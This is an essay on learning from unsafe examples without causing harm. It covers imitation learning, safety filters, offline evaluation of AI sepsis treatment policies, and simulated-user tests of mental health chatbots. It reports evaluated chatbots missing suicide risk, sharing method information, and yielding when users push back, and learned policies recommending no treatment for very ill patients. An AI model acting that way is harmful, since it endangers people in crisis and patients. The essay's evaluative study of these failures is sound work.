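Instead of learning by trial and error, a system can copy people who already do the task well. This makes it much safer at the start than a system that acts randomly, but copying is never perfect. A small steering error can put a car in a position that the human drivers were never in, so the system has no example of how to recover.

Examples of unsafe behavior can show a system what to avoid. *OSIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2026) assumes that engineers have many demonstrations that succeed at the task but vary in how safe they are, and a few that are clearly unsafe. For driving, these might be a large collection of ordinary trips and some recordings of drivers running red lights. Nobody has to mark which moment in a recording was dangerous.

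OSIL first trains a cost model that gives each action a score between 0 and 1. If C(bad) and C(mixed) are the total scores, with later actions counting for less, of one recording from each collection, the model's probability that the bad one is worse is

e^C(bad) / (e^C(bad) + e^C(mixed))

Totals of 3 and 1 would give a probability of 88 per cent. Training pushes this probability towards 100 per cent, which raises the scores of actions typical of the bad recordings. The system then learns to copy the mixed collection while keeping its predicted cost low. Because it learns only from recordings, it causes no incidents during training.

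The researchers tested OSIL on six simulated tasks in which robots had to respect a speed limit or move around hazards. Averaged over the tasks, it beat the best competing method on safety by a factor of nearly 2.8. As they reduced the number of bad recordings in one navigation task from 50 to 5, safety gradually worsened, which they attribute to the smaller sets covering fewer kinds of bad behaviour. For example, a cost model trained only on recordings of drivers running red lights is unlikely to give tailgating a high score.

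These results don't show that bad examples are necessary. The simplest method in the comparison copied the whole mixed collection, including its unsafe parts, and the researchers did not test a system that copied only safe demonstrations. Rahtz and colleagues removed the unsafe recordings and found no significant difference, but people in their experiment were also labelling imaginary danger. Bad examples probably matter most when the system has no other way to learn what is dangerous.

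A developer could get the examples without new injuries, by using Tessa's advice to count calories or by asking experienced counsellors to write the worst replies they can think of. Either would teach a chatbot something about known mistakes. The developer still has to know which examples are bad and whether they cover the ways the chatbot could fail, and counsellors are unlikely to think of every possible failure.

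### Filters that override the system

A safety filter checks every action a learning system proposes against a set of states that engineers know to be safe. A state belongs to the set only if it is safe now and a fallback, such as braking, can keep the system safe from then on. If the proposed action would take the system outside the set, the filter carries out the fallback instead. The learning system can try any other action.

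Suppose a car is approaching a stopped lorry at speed v and can brake at rate b. Its stopping distance is v²/(2b), so the filter must begin braking before the gap becomes shorter than that. At 15 metres per second, with braking of 6 metres per second squared, the distance is about 19 metres. Engineers can measure braking on an empty track, so this calculation requires no crash data.

The filter's protection depends on accurate figures for braking. On a wet road that halves the braking rate, the car needs 37.5 metres to stop. A filter still set for a dry road might begin braking at 20 metres, and the car would hit the lorry at about 10 metres per second. Pedestrians are harder to allow for than lorries. A filter that guarded against everything a pedestrian could do might never let a car drive beside a pavement, so engineers have to assume some limit on how people move.

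The filter also has to detect danger without relying on the software it checks. Volvo's emergency braking, which Uber had switched off before the Tempe crash, was a simple filter of this kind.

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) reports that, in two simulated navigation tasks, a system with a valid safety filter had no safety violations during training and earned at least as much reward as two standard methods. When the filter instead relied on an approximate, error-prone estimate of safety, violations fell significantly but not to zero.

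Engineers who don't know which states are safe can try to learn this, but dangerous mistakes can happen during the learning. *Kernel-Based Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an algorithm that learns a boundary around the safe states as it trains. Violations became much rarer later in training, so most of the harm in a real setting would have come early, while the boundary was still inaccurate.

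Counselling has no formula for safety like the one for a car's stopping distance, so the nearest thing to a known safe set is a list of replies that experts have checked, as in the original version of the Tessa chatbot. Even a checked reply can be wrong for a particular person, so a filter would also have to recognise who is in danger. A filter that relied on Koko's classifier would have missed many of those people.

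### Learning about a catastrophe before it happens

A system can learn what a catastrophe is without data from one, if somebody can already recognise or deduce what would be catastrophic. In the Pong experiment, the person stopped all 120 catastrophes used to train the classifier. Saunders and colleagues also suggest that a system with a good model of the world could predict some catastrophes by itself, as chemists know to avoid certain substances that no human has been exposed to.

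This counts against the argument's third premise, that nothing harmless provides the same information as a real incident. The information needed for a car approaching a lorry can come entirely from harmless measurements. Much of what a chatbot needs comes from counsellors, whose profession learned many of the warning signs by studying people who died. Using that knowledge causes no new deaths, but it is limited to past experience.

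Sometimes the experts don't recognise the danger either, as with the heart drugs that suppressed extra heartbeats but made patients more likely to die. If cardiologists in the 1980s had trained a system to prescribe drugs by judging imaginary treatments, most of them would probably have approved of those drugs. A cardiologist overseeing the system's decisions would have allowed the prescription, and a filter based on cardiologists' beliefs would have treated a steadier heartbeat as safe. None of these methods would have revealed that the drugs were killing patients, because the experts they relied on didn't know.

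## Learning from records of past treatment

In the 1980s, doctors prescribed the heart drugs encainide and flecainide, and hospitals recorded both the prescriptions and the patients' deaths. A program that searches such records might find a danger that no expert has recognised. The search causes no new injuries because the harm has already happened, but careless handling of the records can still hurt the people in them.

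Medicine suits this approach well. Intensive care units record each patient's blood pressure, test results, drug doses and survival, and researchers can use a large public collection of such records called MIMIC-III. Doctors also treat similar patients differently, so the records contain the results of several treatments for the same condition.

Much of the research concerns sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Doctors treat it with fluid through a drip and with vasopressors, drugs that narrow the blood vessels to raise blood pressure. Too little treatment leaves the organs without enough blood, while too much fluid can collect in the lungs. Nobody knows the best balance, and doctors may have to adjust the treatment many times over several days.

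### Judging a policy by other people's decisions

Suppose a program has produced a new policy for treating sepsis. Estimating how well it would work from records made under another policy, in this case the doctors', is called off-policy evaluation. The usual method gives more weight to patients whose treatment resembled what the new policy recommends:

V = (1/N) × Σ wᵢ × Rᵢ

wᵢ = Π π_new(aₜ | sₜ) / π_doctors(aₜ | sₜ)

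V is the estimated survival rate under the new policy and N is the number of patients. Rᵢ is 1 if patient i survived and 0 if not. To calculate the weight wᵢ, researchers take each decision in that patient's treatment and divide the probability that the new policy would choose the treatment the patient received (a) in that situation (s) by the probability that doctors would. They then multiply these ratios together. Engineers make the same correction when they use importance sampling in a simulator, but they can choose which situations to simulate, while the doctors' decisions have already determined what is in the records.

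Most learned policies recommend exactly one treatment in each situation. The top of the fraction is then 1 if the doctor gave that treatment and 0 otherwise, so a single disagreement reduces the patient's weight to zero.

If doctors agree with the policy 60 per cent of the time at each of ten steps, about 0.6 per cent of patients (0.6¹⁰) will have followed it throughout. In a hospital with 10,000 patient records, only about 60 would be informative, and each would represent about 165 patients. If a fifth of those 60 patients died, the 95 per cent margin of error on the death rate would be about plus or minus 10 percentage points, too wide to detect most real improvements in treatment. With twenty steps, the expected number of informative records falls below one.

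The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted patients that would give an equally precise estimate. The usual formula is (Σw)² / Σw², where w is each patient's weight. If 59 of the 60 patients have a weight of 1 and the last has a weight of 59, the effective sample size is about 4, because one patient has half of the total weight.

In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) trained a sepsis treatment policy on real patient records from MIMIC-III and tested it on the records of 3,855 other patients. On average, only 25 of these patients had received treatment that matched the policy throughout, and they had stayed in intensive care for about 15 hours, compared with 52 hours for patients in general. Even a policy that always chose the doctors' most common treatment matched only 167 patients. The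 estimates of how well a policy would perform therefore depended on a small group of patients whose stays were too short for the policy and the doctors to disagree often.

One remedy is to let the policy recommend several treatments. If doctors chose one of the acceptable treatments 90 per cent of the time, about 3,500 of the 10,000 patients would count. Gottesman and colleagues point out that this also leaves the final choice to the doctor. But a policy that accepts nearly everything doctors already do can't improve on them by much.

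### Confounding

More records would narrow the margin of error, but they wouldn't correct for confounding, which arises here from the reasons doctors had for choosing a treatment. The sickest patients usually get the strongest treatment and are also the most likely to die, so a good treatment can look deadly.

Suppose a drug cuts the death rate from 50 to 40 per cent in severely ill patients and from 10 to 8 per cent in mildly ill ones. Doctors give it to 450 of 500 severely ill patients and to 50 of 500 mildly ill ones. Of the 500 people who get the drug, 184 die, compared with 70 of the 500 who don't. A program that ignored severity would estimate that the drug more than doubles the risk of death, although the drug reduces the risk by a fifth in both groups.

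To judge a treatment from past records, researchers can compare patients who were equally ill, but only if the records show how ill they were. A doctor may give more of a drug because the patient's skin has turned grey, without recording the reason. According to Gottesman and colleagues, no statistical test can prove that the records include every factor that affected both the treatment and the result, so researchers have to rely on clinicians' knowledge of the disease.

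Researchers can also lose information that the records do contain. To make the calculation manageable, they often sort patients into groups and treat everyone in a group as being in the same situation. When Gottesman and colleagues repeated their sorting into 100 groups from different random starting points, the resulting policies agreed with the original on only 26 per cent of treatment choices, so most of the recommendations depended on an arbitrary starting point.

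Confounding would also have made the heart drugs hard to judge from records. The patients who received them were already at high risk, so deaths caused by the drugs could have been blamed on heart disease. The CAST trial avoided this problem by assigning the drugs at random.

### Why untested treatments look best

A learning program selects the treatment with the best estimated result, and the estimates with the largest errors are usually those based on the fewest patients. Suppose 30 per cent of patients die under the standard treatment. Doctors have tried twenty alternatives on three patients each, and every alternative is exactly as good as the standard treatment. The chance that all three patients survived is 34 per cent for each alternative, so at least one of the twenty almost certainly has a perfect record. A program that picks the highest survival rate will recommend an alternative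 with a perfect record over the standard treatment.

Gottesman and colleagues saw a dangerous version of this error, in which their learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Nearly all such patients in the records had received aggressive treatment, and many had died. The algorithm had almost no data on leaving them untreated, and it rated that option above treatments with known bad results.

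The evaluation can hide such a mistake. When the team used one standard method to compare several policies, a policy of never giving fluid or vasopressors appeared best. The only patients whose treatment had matched that policy throughout were those doctors had judged well enough to need neither, and they usually survived.

### The AI Clinician

The best-known attempt to learn treatment from records is the AI Clinician, which Komorowski, Celi and colleagues introduced in 2018 in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They took about 17,000 intensive care admissions from the MIMIC-III database and trained the program on most of them. They divided each stay into four-hour periods, sorted the patients' conditions into 750 states, and combined five levels of fluid with five levels of vasopressor to make 25 possible treatments. The program received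 100 points when a patient survived and lost 100 when a patient died.

The team built 500 versions of the AI Clinician, chose the one that scored best on a cautious estimate, and tested it on records of about 79,000 admissions to other hospitals. The estimated score was 84.5 for the AI Clinician and 56.9 for the doctors. Patients whose doses had matched its recommendations had the lowest death rate. The researchers concluded that its treatments were on average reliably better than those of human clinicians, but said it needed testing in clinical trials. Imperial College London announced the work under the headline *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients*.

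The size of the estimated benefit is a reason for doubt. Survival scored 100 points and death −100, so an average of 84.5 means that at most about 8 per cent of patients die. In the test records, 16.4 per cent of patients died in hospital. The AI Clinician would therefore have had to halve deaths by adjusting two familiar treatments. The team noted that attempts to reduce sepsis deaths with new treatments had failed for over a decade.

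The finding that patients did best when their doses matched the recommendations is also weak evidence. A few months earlier, Gottesman and colleagues, including three of the AI Clinician's creators, had examined this kind of comparison by plotting death rates against the gap between the dose given and the dose recommended. Their learned policy produced a U-shaped curve, with the lowest death rate where the gap was zero, but so did policies of random treatment and no treatment. Very ill patients receive large doses, far from the small ones that all three policies mostly recommended, so the curve mainly reflected how ill the patients were.

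Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, noticed that a policy of giving no drugs had outscored the doctors in most of the AI Clinician team's own 500 evaluations. They attributed this partly to how the evaluations weighted patients. When a very sick patient dies despite vigorous treatment, the death counts against the doctors, but it has almost no weight in the score of a policy that would have treated the patient differently. A policy can therefore score better by differing from the doctors' treatment in the hardest cases.

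They also criticised the four-hour periods. Within one period, a patient's blood pressure can collapse and a doctor can restore it with a vasopressor. The average for the period may then look normal, and the program may learn that vasopressors suit people with normal blood pressure.

Jeter and colleagues asked for the AI Clinician's code but hadn't received it months later, so they built their own version, using one-hour periods and only patients who had received both treatments. For one patient, it recommended no treatment during hours of dangerously low blood pressure. This shows that the method can produce a harmful policy with a high score, but it isn't direct evidence of what the original AI Clinician would have recommended. *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019), the original team's response to questions about its work,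 gives further details of the method.

A randomised trial has since tested the AI Clinician's general advice to give less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors usually did. In the ARISE FLUIDS trial, Peake, Macdonald and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,000 emergency patients with septic shock, the severe form in which blood pressure stays low, to less fluid with early vasopressors or to more fluid with later vasopressors. In both groups, the median patient spent 76 of the next 90 days alive and out of hospital. Fluid on the lungs occurred in 0.6 per cent of the group assigned less fluid and 5 per cent of the group assigned more. The AI Clinician adjusts its doses to each patient, so the trial doesn't rule out a benefit from its advice, but it suggests that a general shift towards vasopressors wouldn't produce a large one.

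### Learning what to avoid

A program can also use recorded deaths to learn which treatments to avoid, without trying to find the best one. *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (Fatemi, Killian and colleagues, 2021) defines a dead-end as a condition from which the patient will die whatever the doctors do next. Under the paper's rule, the more likely a treatment is to lead to a dead-end or immediate death, the less often doctors should choose it. If that probability is above 80 per cent, doctors should choose the treatment no more than 20 per cent of the time.

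To estimate the danger, the team trained a neural network with a score of −1 for each death and 0 for everything else. If D(s, a) is the lowest probability of death that doctors could achieve after giving treatment a in situation s, the limit on choosing that treatment is

π(a | s) ≤ 1 − D(s, a)

A second network estimates the chance of recovery, as a check on the first. The program warns about a treatment when both networks' estimates pass set thresholds.

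Identifying a treatment to avoid is easier than identifying the best one because it requires less information. To show that one of 25 treatments is the best, researchers need good estimates for all 25. To warn against a treatment, they mainly need to know what happened to patients who received it. The doctor can then choose among the others, even if nobody knows which is best. Errors are also less dangerous when a program only gives warnings. Networks of this kind tend to overestimate how well patients will do, which leads to a missed warning in such a program but can lead a program searching for the best treatment to recommend something harmful.

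The easier question is still hard to answer. D assumes the best possible care after the treatment, so the network has to estimate how well later treatments could have worked. Confounding remains a problem, because doctors may give a last-resort treatment to someone who is already dying. Some patients in the records also died after doctors withdrew life support, and a program might wrongly attribute their deaths to the treatments they received in their last hours.

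Fatemi and colleagues trained the networks on MIMIC-III and tested them on 2,942 other patients, 282 of whom died. The program flagged more than 12 per cent of the treatments given to these 282 patients 24 hours before death, with a false-positive rate of 0.6 per cent. Before the first warning, patients who later died looked much like those who survived, which the researchers take as evidence that the two groups were similar at the start. But the patients may have differed in ways nobody recorded. The team didn't test the method on another hospital's records or ask clinicians to review the warnings, so it's unknown whether heeding them would save anyone.

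### OVISS

Doctors usually treat septic shock with the vasopressor norepinephrine and may later add another, vasopressin. The OVISS study, *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025), used reinforcement learning only to decide, hour by hour, whether to start vasopressin. The team trained the program on data from 3,608 patients in California and tested it on data from 10,217 patients at 227 other American hospitals.

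The learned rule would have given vasopressin to 87 per cent of the patients in the test, whereas doctors gave it to 31 per cent. It would also have started the drug earlier, when patients were on lower doses of norepinephrine. The odds of dying in hospital were 19 per cent lower when treatment matched the rule, after adjusting for recorded differences between patients.

OVISS is stronger than the earlier work because the decision was simpler, the one-hour periods lost less detail than four-hour ones, and the researchers looked for signs of confounding. For example, they checked whether following the rule was associated with whether a death fell in an odd or an even hour, which the rule couldn't plausibly affect, and found no significant association.

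Other checks were less reassuring. An unrecorded factor could explain the whole result if it were associated with both matching the rule and the risk of death by a factor of about 1.46. Associations that strong are plausible, because doctors can see things at the bedside that never reach the database. The reduction in deaths was also no longer statistically significant when the team used two-hour periods, weighted the program's rewards equally, or gave somewhat less weight to later results. Among patients who received vasopressin and for whom the rule also recommended it, only 14 per cent started it in the recommended hour, so there is little direct evidence about that exact timing.

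Randomised trials of vasopressin itself suggest a smaller effect. *ABC'S of AI* (2026), a guide for clinicians, cites a combined estimate that vasopressin and similar drugs reduce the risk of death by 5 per cent, with an interval from a 13 per cent reduction to a 4 per cent increase, and therefore advises caution about the larger benefit in OVISS. Better timing could explain some of the difference. *Modulation of the Vasopressin System in Distributive and Cardiogenic Shock* (2026) reports that one large trial found no overall benefit, but that among less severely ill patients, 35.8 per cent of those given vasopressin had died by 90 days, compared with 46.1 per cent of those not given it.

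But confounding could explain why timing appears to matter. Rimawi (2025), in *When to Press on Vasopressin in Septic Shock Patients*, describes data in which patients who started vasopressin at higher norepinephrine doses died more often, and attributes this to how ill they already were. The critical care physician Natalie Achamallah said in CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality* that OVISS doesn't show that reinforcement learning makes these decisions better than clinicians do.

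### Trials with new patients

A trial called VASSPR is studying the question that OVISS raised, but it is not testing the OVISS rule. According to *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock*, the trial randomly assigns hospitals to encourage starting vasopressin at a norepinephrine dose of either 0.1 or 0.4 micrograms per kilogram per minute. In the OVISS test, the median norepinephrine dose when patients started vasopressin was 0.20 under the rule and 0.37 under the doctors. BiotechHunter's *Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic Trial* lists 2,050 participants and a completion date of 31 July 2026 for the main results, but no results appear to have been published by early October. If the lower threshold saves lives, that will support starting vasopressin earlier, as the OVISS rule did, but it won't show whether the hour-by-hour rule is better than a fixed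 threshold.

The AI Clinician has reached hospitals, but its bedside study aimed to confirm that the software worked reliably in real time, not to find out whether it saves lives. Imperial College London's *Passive evaluation in operational environment of the AI Clinician decision support system* describes an observational study in four British intensive care units. The registry entry for *AI Clinician XP2* gives a target of 64 participants and lists the study's status as unknown, with no update since February 2023.

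*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) examines how doctors respond to AI advice on sepsis. Critical care physicians chose treatments for patient cases, and experts rated the choices. The ratings can show whether the advice brings doctors closer to expert opinion, but they can't reveal a danger that the experts have missed.

The clearest progress is in diabetes. *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning* describes a program that learned insulin dosing by practising on a model of patients. The researchers compared it with doctors and then tried it on 16 people. Average blood sugar fell from 11.1 to 8.6 millimoles per litre, with no episodes of severely low blood sugar. The trial had no comparison group, so some of the fall may have come from closer care.

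*Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control* reports a randomised trial of another AI dosing system in 149 adults. According to the review *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* (2026), patients' glucose was in the target range 76.4 per cent of the time with the system and 73.6 per cent with senior physicians, so the system was no worse than the physicians by the trial's standard. The review describes the system as driven by machine learning, which may not mean reinforcement learning.

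Insulin dosing is an easier problem than sepsis treatment because doctors can measure glucose several times a day and see the effect of each dose. In sepsis, the outcome that matters is survival, which may be known only after dozens of decisions. But glucose is a surrogate measure, and neither trial was large enough to show whether patients live longer.

For most other treatments, the evidence still comes from old records. In *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea*, Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025) warn that earlier studies often used methods that could make a policy fit its training records too closely and distort its evaluation. They propose a more careful procedure, but they too tested it on past patients.

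### A treatment nobody has given

Suppose a program recommends a dose of fluid twice as large as any doctor has ever given. The doctors' probability of choosing it is zero, so calculating the weight would require dividing by zero. No patient in the records received that dose, so the effective sample size is zero, and a million more records of the same kind would not change that.

A program can estimate the effect of a dose that doesn't appear in the records by extending a pattern. If survival improves as the dose of fluid rises from one litre to three, a straight line through the data predicts that six litres will be better still. But the patient's lungs may fill with fluid at five. Someone who knows how the body works could foresee this danger, but not from the records alone. Gottesman and colleagues advise researchers to consider only treatments that doctors have used often enough to evaluate.

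*Preventing relapse in ulcerative colitis remission maintenance* (2026) follows similar advice. It describes a program for choosing herbal prescriptions that could recommend only levels of treatment already present in the records. The researchers still call the program's policy a source of hypotheses for trials, partly because patients whose treatment matched the policy may have received better care overall.

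A partial exception is a new sequence of familiar steps. Suppose some patients received early vasopressors followed by a lot of fluid, and others received late vasopressors followed by little fluid. A program can estimate the effect of early vasopressors followed by little fluid by joining the first half of one group's treatment to the second half of the other's. This works only if the patient's recorded condition at the midpoint reflects everything about the earlier treatment that affects what happens next. If early vasopressors cause damage that doesn't show up in the measurements until later, the estimate will be wrong.

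Old records are therefore a stronger objection to the argument's third premise, that nothing harmless provides the same information as a real incident, when a system chooses among existing treatments than when it proposes a new one. The records include real deaths, some from causes no expert recognised, and studying them causes no further deaths. But somebody had to receive each treatment before its effects could be recorded.

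A counselling chatbot is close to being a new treatment. A developer could collect transcripts from human counsellors, but they would almost certainly not contain the exact sentence the chatbot proposes. The developer could find enough matches for a comparison by grouping replies into types, such as asking about suicide or giving a helpline number, but this would ignore the wording, which may determine whether the person answers honestly. The transcripts also often end before anyone knows what happened to the person. Someone in crisis may confide more in a machine, or may stop replying on learning that no person is there, and transcripts of human counsellors contain no examples of either.

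## Simulated people in place of people in crisis

Transcripts of human counsellors cannot show how someone in crisis responds to a chatbot, so developers have begun to simulate those conversations. They instruct a language model, called a simulated user, to play a person in distress and talk to the chatbot they want to test, so that nobody gets hurt if the chatbot overlooks a warning sign.

The alternatives to simulating people in crisis all have drawbacks. A fixed script doesn't work, because each message has to fit what the chatbot has just written. In *VERA-MH*, Belli, Bentley and colleagues (2026) decided against paying people to play someone in crisis because it is expensive and raises ethical questions. Clinical trials of chatbots, such as the Therabot trial, tend to exclude people at high risk, as Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues (2026) point out in *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*.

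General tests of medical chatbots contain very few crises. In *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation* (2026), Rajkomar, Sudarshan and colleagues sorted 18,707 consumer questions from six public benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Only 73 mentioned suicidal thoughts and 36 mentioned self-harm, together less than 0.7 per cent. That share may not be low, since OpenAI estimates that 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, but the small number of cases is a problem. Of the 73 questions about suicidal thoughts, 62 came from posts on a medical forum and only 9 from the group of benchmarks that includes back-and-forth conversations. A chatbot that mishandled one such case in five would still handle all nine correctly 13 per cent of the time.

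Developers can make crises as common as they like among simulated users, much as importance sampling makes dangerous traffic more common in tests. But nobody has the data on real conversations needed to reweight the results, so the failure rates in these tests are not estimates of how often chatbots fail in ordinary use.

### How VERA-MH works

VERA-MH is an open-source test of how chatbots respond to people who may be suicidal. Staff at Spring Health, an American mental health care company, developed it, then revised it after comments from outside clinicians, AI developers and people who have had suicidal thoughts.

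The test starts with a persona, a description of the person the language model will play. Belli and colleagues use 100 personas, of which 30 are at high risk of suicide, 30 at medium risk, 30 at low risk and 10 at no risk. Each also has an age, gender, history, level of isolation and level of openness about suicidal thoughts. The team assigned these traits randomly and independently, although many of them are correlated in real people. It left out race and withheld the personas' names from the model because language models tend to turn such details into stereotypes.

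The simulated user and the chatbot then exchange messages for up to 30 turns. The length matters because people often reveal danger late or in passing. Someone might not mention until their tenth message that they have given away their belongings. Early simulated users wrote several polished paragraphs at a time, thanked the chatbot profusely and described their moods between asterisks. So the team told the model playing the user to write as its persona would, and to end the conversation once the chatbot had nothing more to offer.

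Another language model, called the judge, grades the conversation using a rubric that clinicians wrote. The rubric covers whether the chatbot detected signs of risk, asked about them, guided the person to human help, kept the conversation supportive and respected the limits of an AI. The judge rates each of these five dimensions as "best practice", "suboptimal but low potential for harm", "high potential for harm" or "not relevant". It answers up to 35 questions, most of them yes or no, starting with the most serious failures, and the first failure it finds determines the rating on that dimension. A chatbot that missed the remark about belongings would probably receive "high potential for harm".

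The recommended test uses two conversations per persona and two judges. It produces 2,000 ratings (100 × 2 × 2 × 5) and costs about $220 per chatbot. Belli and colleagues ran it on Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Grok 4. They report a grid of 20 percentages for each chatbot instead of a single score. The grid shows where each chatbot fails, but they acknowledge it makes the chatbots harder to compare.

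### Detecting danger without acting on it

*AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, 2026) describes a study in which clinicians used the VERA-MH rubric to rate 90 simulated conversations with GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3. The chatbots almost always responded in some way to signs of risk, and clinicians marked them down for missing a sign in only 1.5 per cent of ratings. But in 53 per cent of ratings, clinicians marked them down for not establishing whether the person was having suicidal thoughts or was in immediate danger. They found that the chatbot had failed to give a specific, working crisis service in 15 per cent of ratings, and that it had shared information about possible suicide methods in about 4 per cent.

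*SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap with simulated teenagers aged 13 to 17. Twelve clinicians helped design the test, which has 106 starting scenarios. The team ran each conversation to a turning point, such as the chatbot refusing to give a diagnosis, then copied it. In one copy the teenager accepted the refusal, and in another they pushed back. The copies were identical up to that point, so the team could measure how much the teenager's reply changed the chatbot's behaviour. The scenarios branched into 983 versions, and the team ran 32,555 conversations with 18 chatbots.

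In about half of these conversations, the chatbot received hidden instructions saying that the user was a teenager and that safety came first. The overall failure rate was 43.3 per cent without the instructions and 24.9 per cent with them. These figures count a chatbot as failing a safety criterion in a scenario if it failed in any version of that scenario. Each scenario had about nine versions, so a chatbot with an independent 6 per cent chance of failing each version would fail at least once in 43 per cent of scenarios. The failure rate in individual conversations was closer to a fifth, at least in those where the teenager received an offer of outside help and the chatbot had no hidden instructions.

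Without the instructions, the rates ranged from 14.0 per cent for GPT-6.1 Sol to 62.4 per cent for Gemini 3.8 Flash. With them, Muse Spark 1.3 did best at 7.5 per cent and Gemini 3.6 Flash did worst at 43.6 per cent.

The instructions worked best on behaviour they explicitly ruled out. Failures involving emotional dependence fell from 54 to 15 per cent, but failures to respond to indirect signs of suicide risk stayed at 52 per cent. When a teenager pushed back against a limit, failures on diagnosing mental illness rose by 11.8 percentage points without the instructions and by 9.9 points with them.

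Mock and colleagues examined the reasoning that nine chatbots wrote out before replying. When the chatbots noted a risk but did not plan every step the rubric required, 58 per cent of replies failed, nearly as many as the 66 per cent that failed when they missed the risk altogether. When they planned every step, 14 per cent failed, although those may have been easier cases. The usual reason for skipping a step was that the teenager had already refused help. Human counsellors face the same dilemma, since pressing the point may drive the teenager away.

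### Harm that builds up over a conversation

A reply that would be kind to most people can make one person's illness worse. Suppose someone with obsessive-compulsive disorder asks a chatbot whether they locked the front door. The chatbot reassures them, they feel better for a few minutes, and then they need to ask again.

*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) introduced SIM-VAIL, a test for loops of this kind. It combined five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder and insecure attachment) with six things a user might want, such as reassurance or help with a risky plan, to make 30 profiles. A simulated user with each profile had three conversations of up to ten turns with each of nine chatbots, for a total of 810. A judge model scored the chatbots' replies from 1 to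 10 on 13 kinds of risk.

Scores for concerning behaviour rose as the conversations went on, most steeply with simulated users who had mania or psychosis. The team also replaced the first seriously concerning reply in a conversation with a safer one and let the conversation continue. Over the next five turns, the chatbot's scores averaged about 0.4 points lower than in the original conversation. The effect is small, but it suggests that an early mistake makes later ones more likely.

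Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an average score of 1.02, almost the lowest possible. GPT-5 came next with 3.02, and Grok 4 had the highest score. Newer versions generally did better than older ones, except for Grok. Anthropic's models had played the users and judged the replies, so the team retested Claude with GPT-5 in both roles, and its score rose to 1.9. The researchers believe this rules out favouritism, but they retested only Claude, so comparing its 1.9 with GPT-5's earlier 3.02 means comparing scores from two different judges. One of the lead researchers works for Microsoft, which also paid for the clinicians' ratings. Microsoft's chatbot, Copilot, was not among the nine tested.

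In SIM-VAIL, the researchers instructed the simulated users to plan messages likely to provoke a failure, and to stop once they had succeeded. The results therefore show what can go wrong with each kind of user, but a real person with mania is not usually trying to make the chatbot fail.

EmoAgent, which Qiu and colleagues introduced in 2025, measures the simulated user instead of the chatbot. According to *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (Suhas, Sherrill and colleagues, 2026), EmoAgent's simulated vulnerable users talked to popular character-playing chatbots, and standard psychiatric questionnaires tracked the users' mental state. It deteriorated in 34.4 per cent of the conversations. An added safety program called EmoGuard significantly reduced that rate.

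The 34.4 per cent is a prediction, not a measured injury rate. A language model has no mood that can get worse, so its answers to a depression questionnaire only predict how the kind of person it simulates would answer after the conversation. The figure is informative about real people only if the prediction is accurate.

### Whether simulated users sound real

In Bentley's study, clinicians rated the realism of VERA-MH's simulated users on a scale from 1 to 5. The median was 4 for how the users presented their problems but only 3 for how they communicated, largely because they repeated themselves. The clinicians recognised the intended level of suicide risk 72 per cent of the time, and when they didn't, they usually judged it lower than the persona specified. Their ratings of how openly the simulated users talked about suicide matched the persona only 37 per cent of the time. This is a serious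 weakness, because people who only hint at suicidal thoughts are the hardest for a chatbot to recognise, and the test may not reliably include them. The team has since given the simulated users a memory of what they have already written, which seems to reduce the repetition.

The other tests did better on realism. In SIM-VAIL, 27 clinicians rated the exchanges 4.15 out of 5 on average and judged only 1 per cent clearly artificial. In SAFE-Teen, clinicians gave the chosen simulator 12 ratings, all "very realistic" or "mostly realistic", but no teenagers checked whether it sounded like them.

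All these ratings measure what seems plausible to a clinician. Belli and colleagues warn that clinicians may be comparing the conversations with therapy sessions, whereas people tend to write to chatbots much more directly. A simulated user can also produce a believable transcript yet behave differently from real people over time. VERA-MH's simulated users leave in frustration when a chatbot stops being useful, so they can't show what happens to people who keep using it. Varadarajan and colleagues surveyed 202 American adults with recent mental health problems who had used AI for emotional support, and 62 per cent had turned to it partly because they didn't want to burden another person. The researchers suggest that such people may keep returning to a chatbot even when its answers are repetitive or inadequate.

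### Whether automated judges agree with clinicians

An automated judge cannot be better validated than the human ratings used to check it, so researchers first measure whether clinicians agree with one another. Bentley reports this as Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for agreement by chance:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Three clinicians rated each of the 90 conversations on five dimensions, which gives 1,350 pairs of ratings. The ratings differed in 229 pairs, or 17 per cent. If the clinicians had assigned the same ratings at random, about 72.2 per cent of pairs would have differed. Alpha, the measure of agreement, is therefore 1 − (229/1,350)/0.722, or about 0.77, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. By convention, an alpha of 0.70 is good enough. But in over a quarter of the disagreements, one clinician had chosen "best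 practice" and another "high potential for harm", because a single item in the rubric can decide the rating.

The judge's agreement with the majority view of three clinicians was 0.81. This does not show that the judge agreed with the clinicians better than they agreed with each other, because a majority view is steadier than any one clinician's view. When the researchers counted the judge as one more rater alongside the clinicians, overall agreement was 0.76. The four language models they tried as judges missed between 15 and 23 per cent of the ratings that the majority had marked "high potential for harm".

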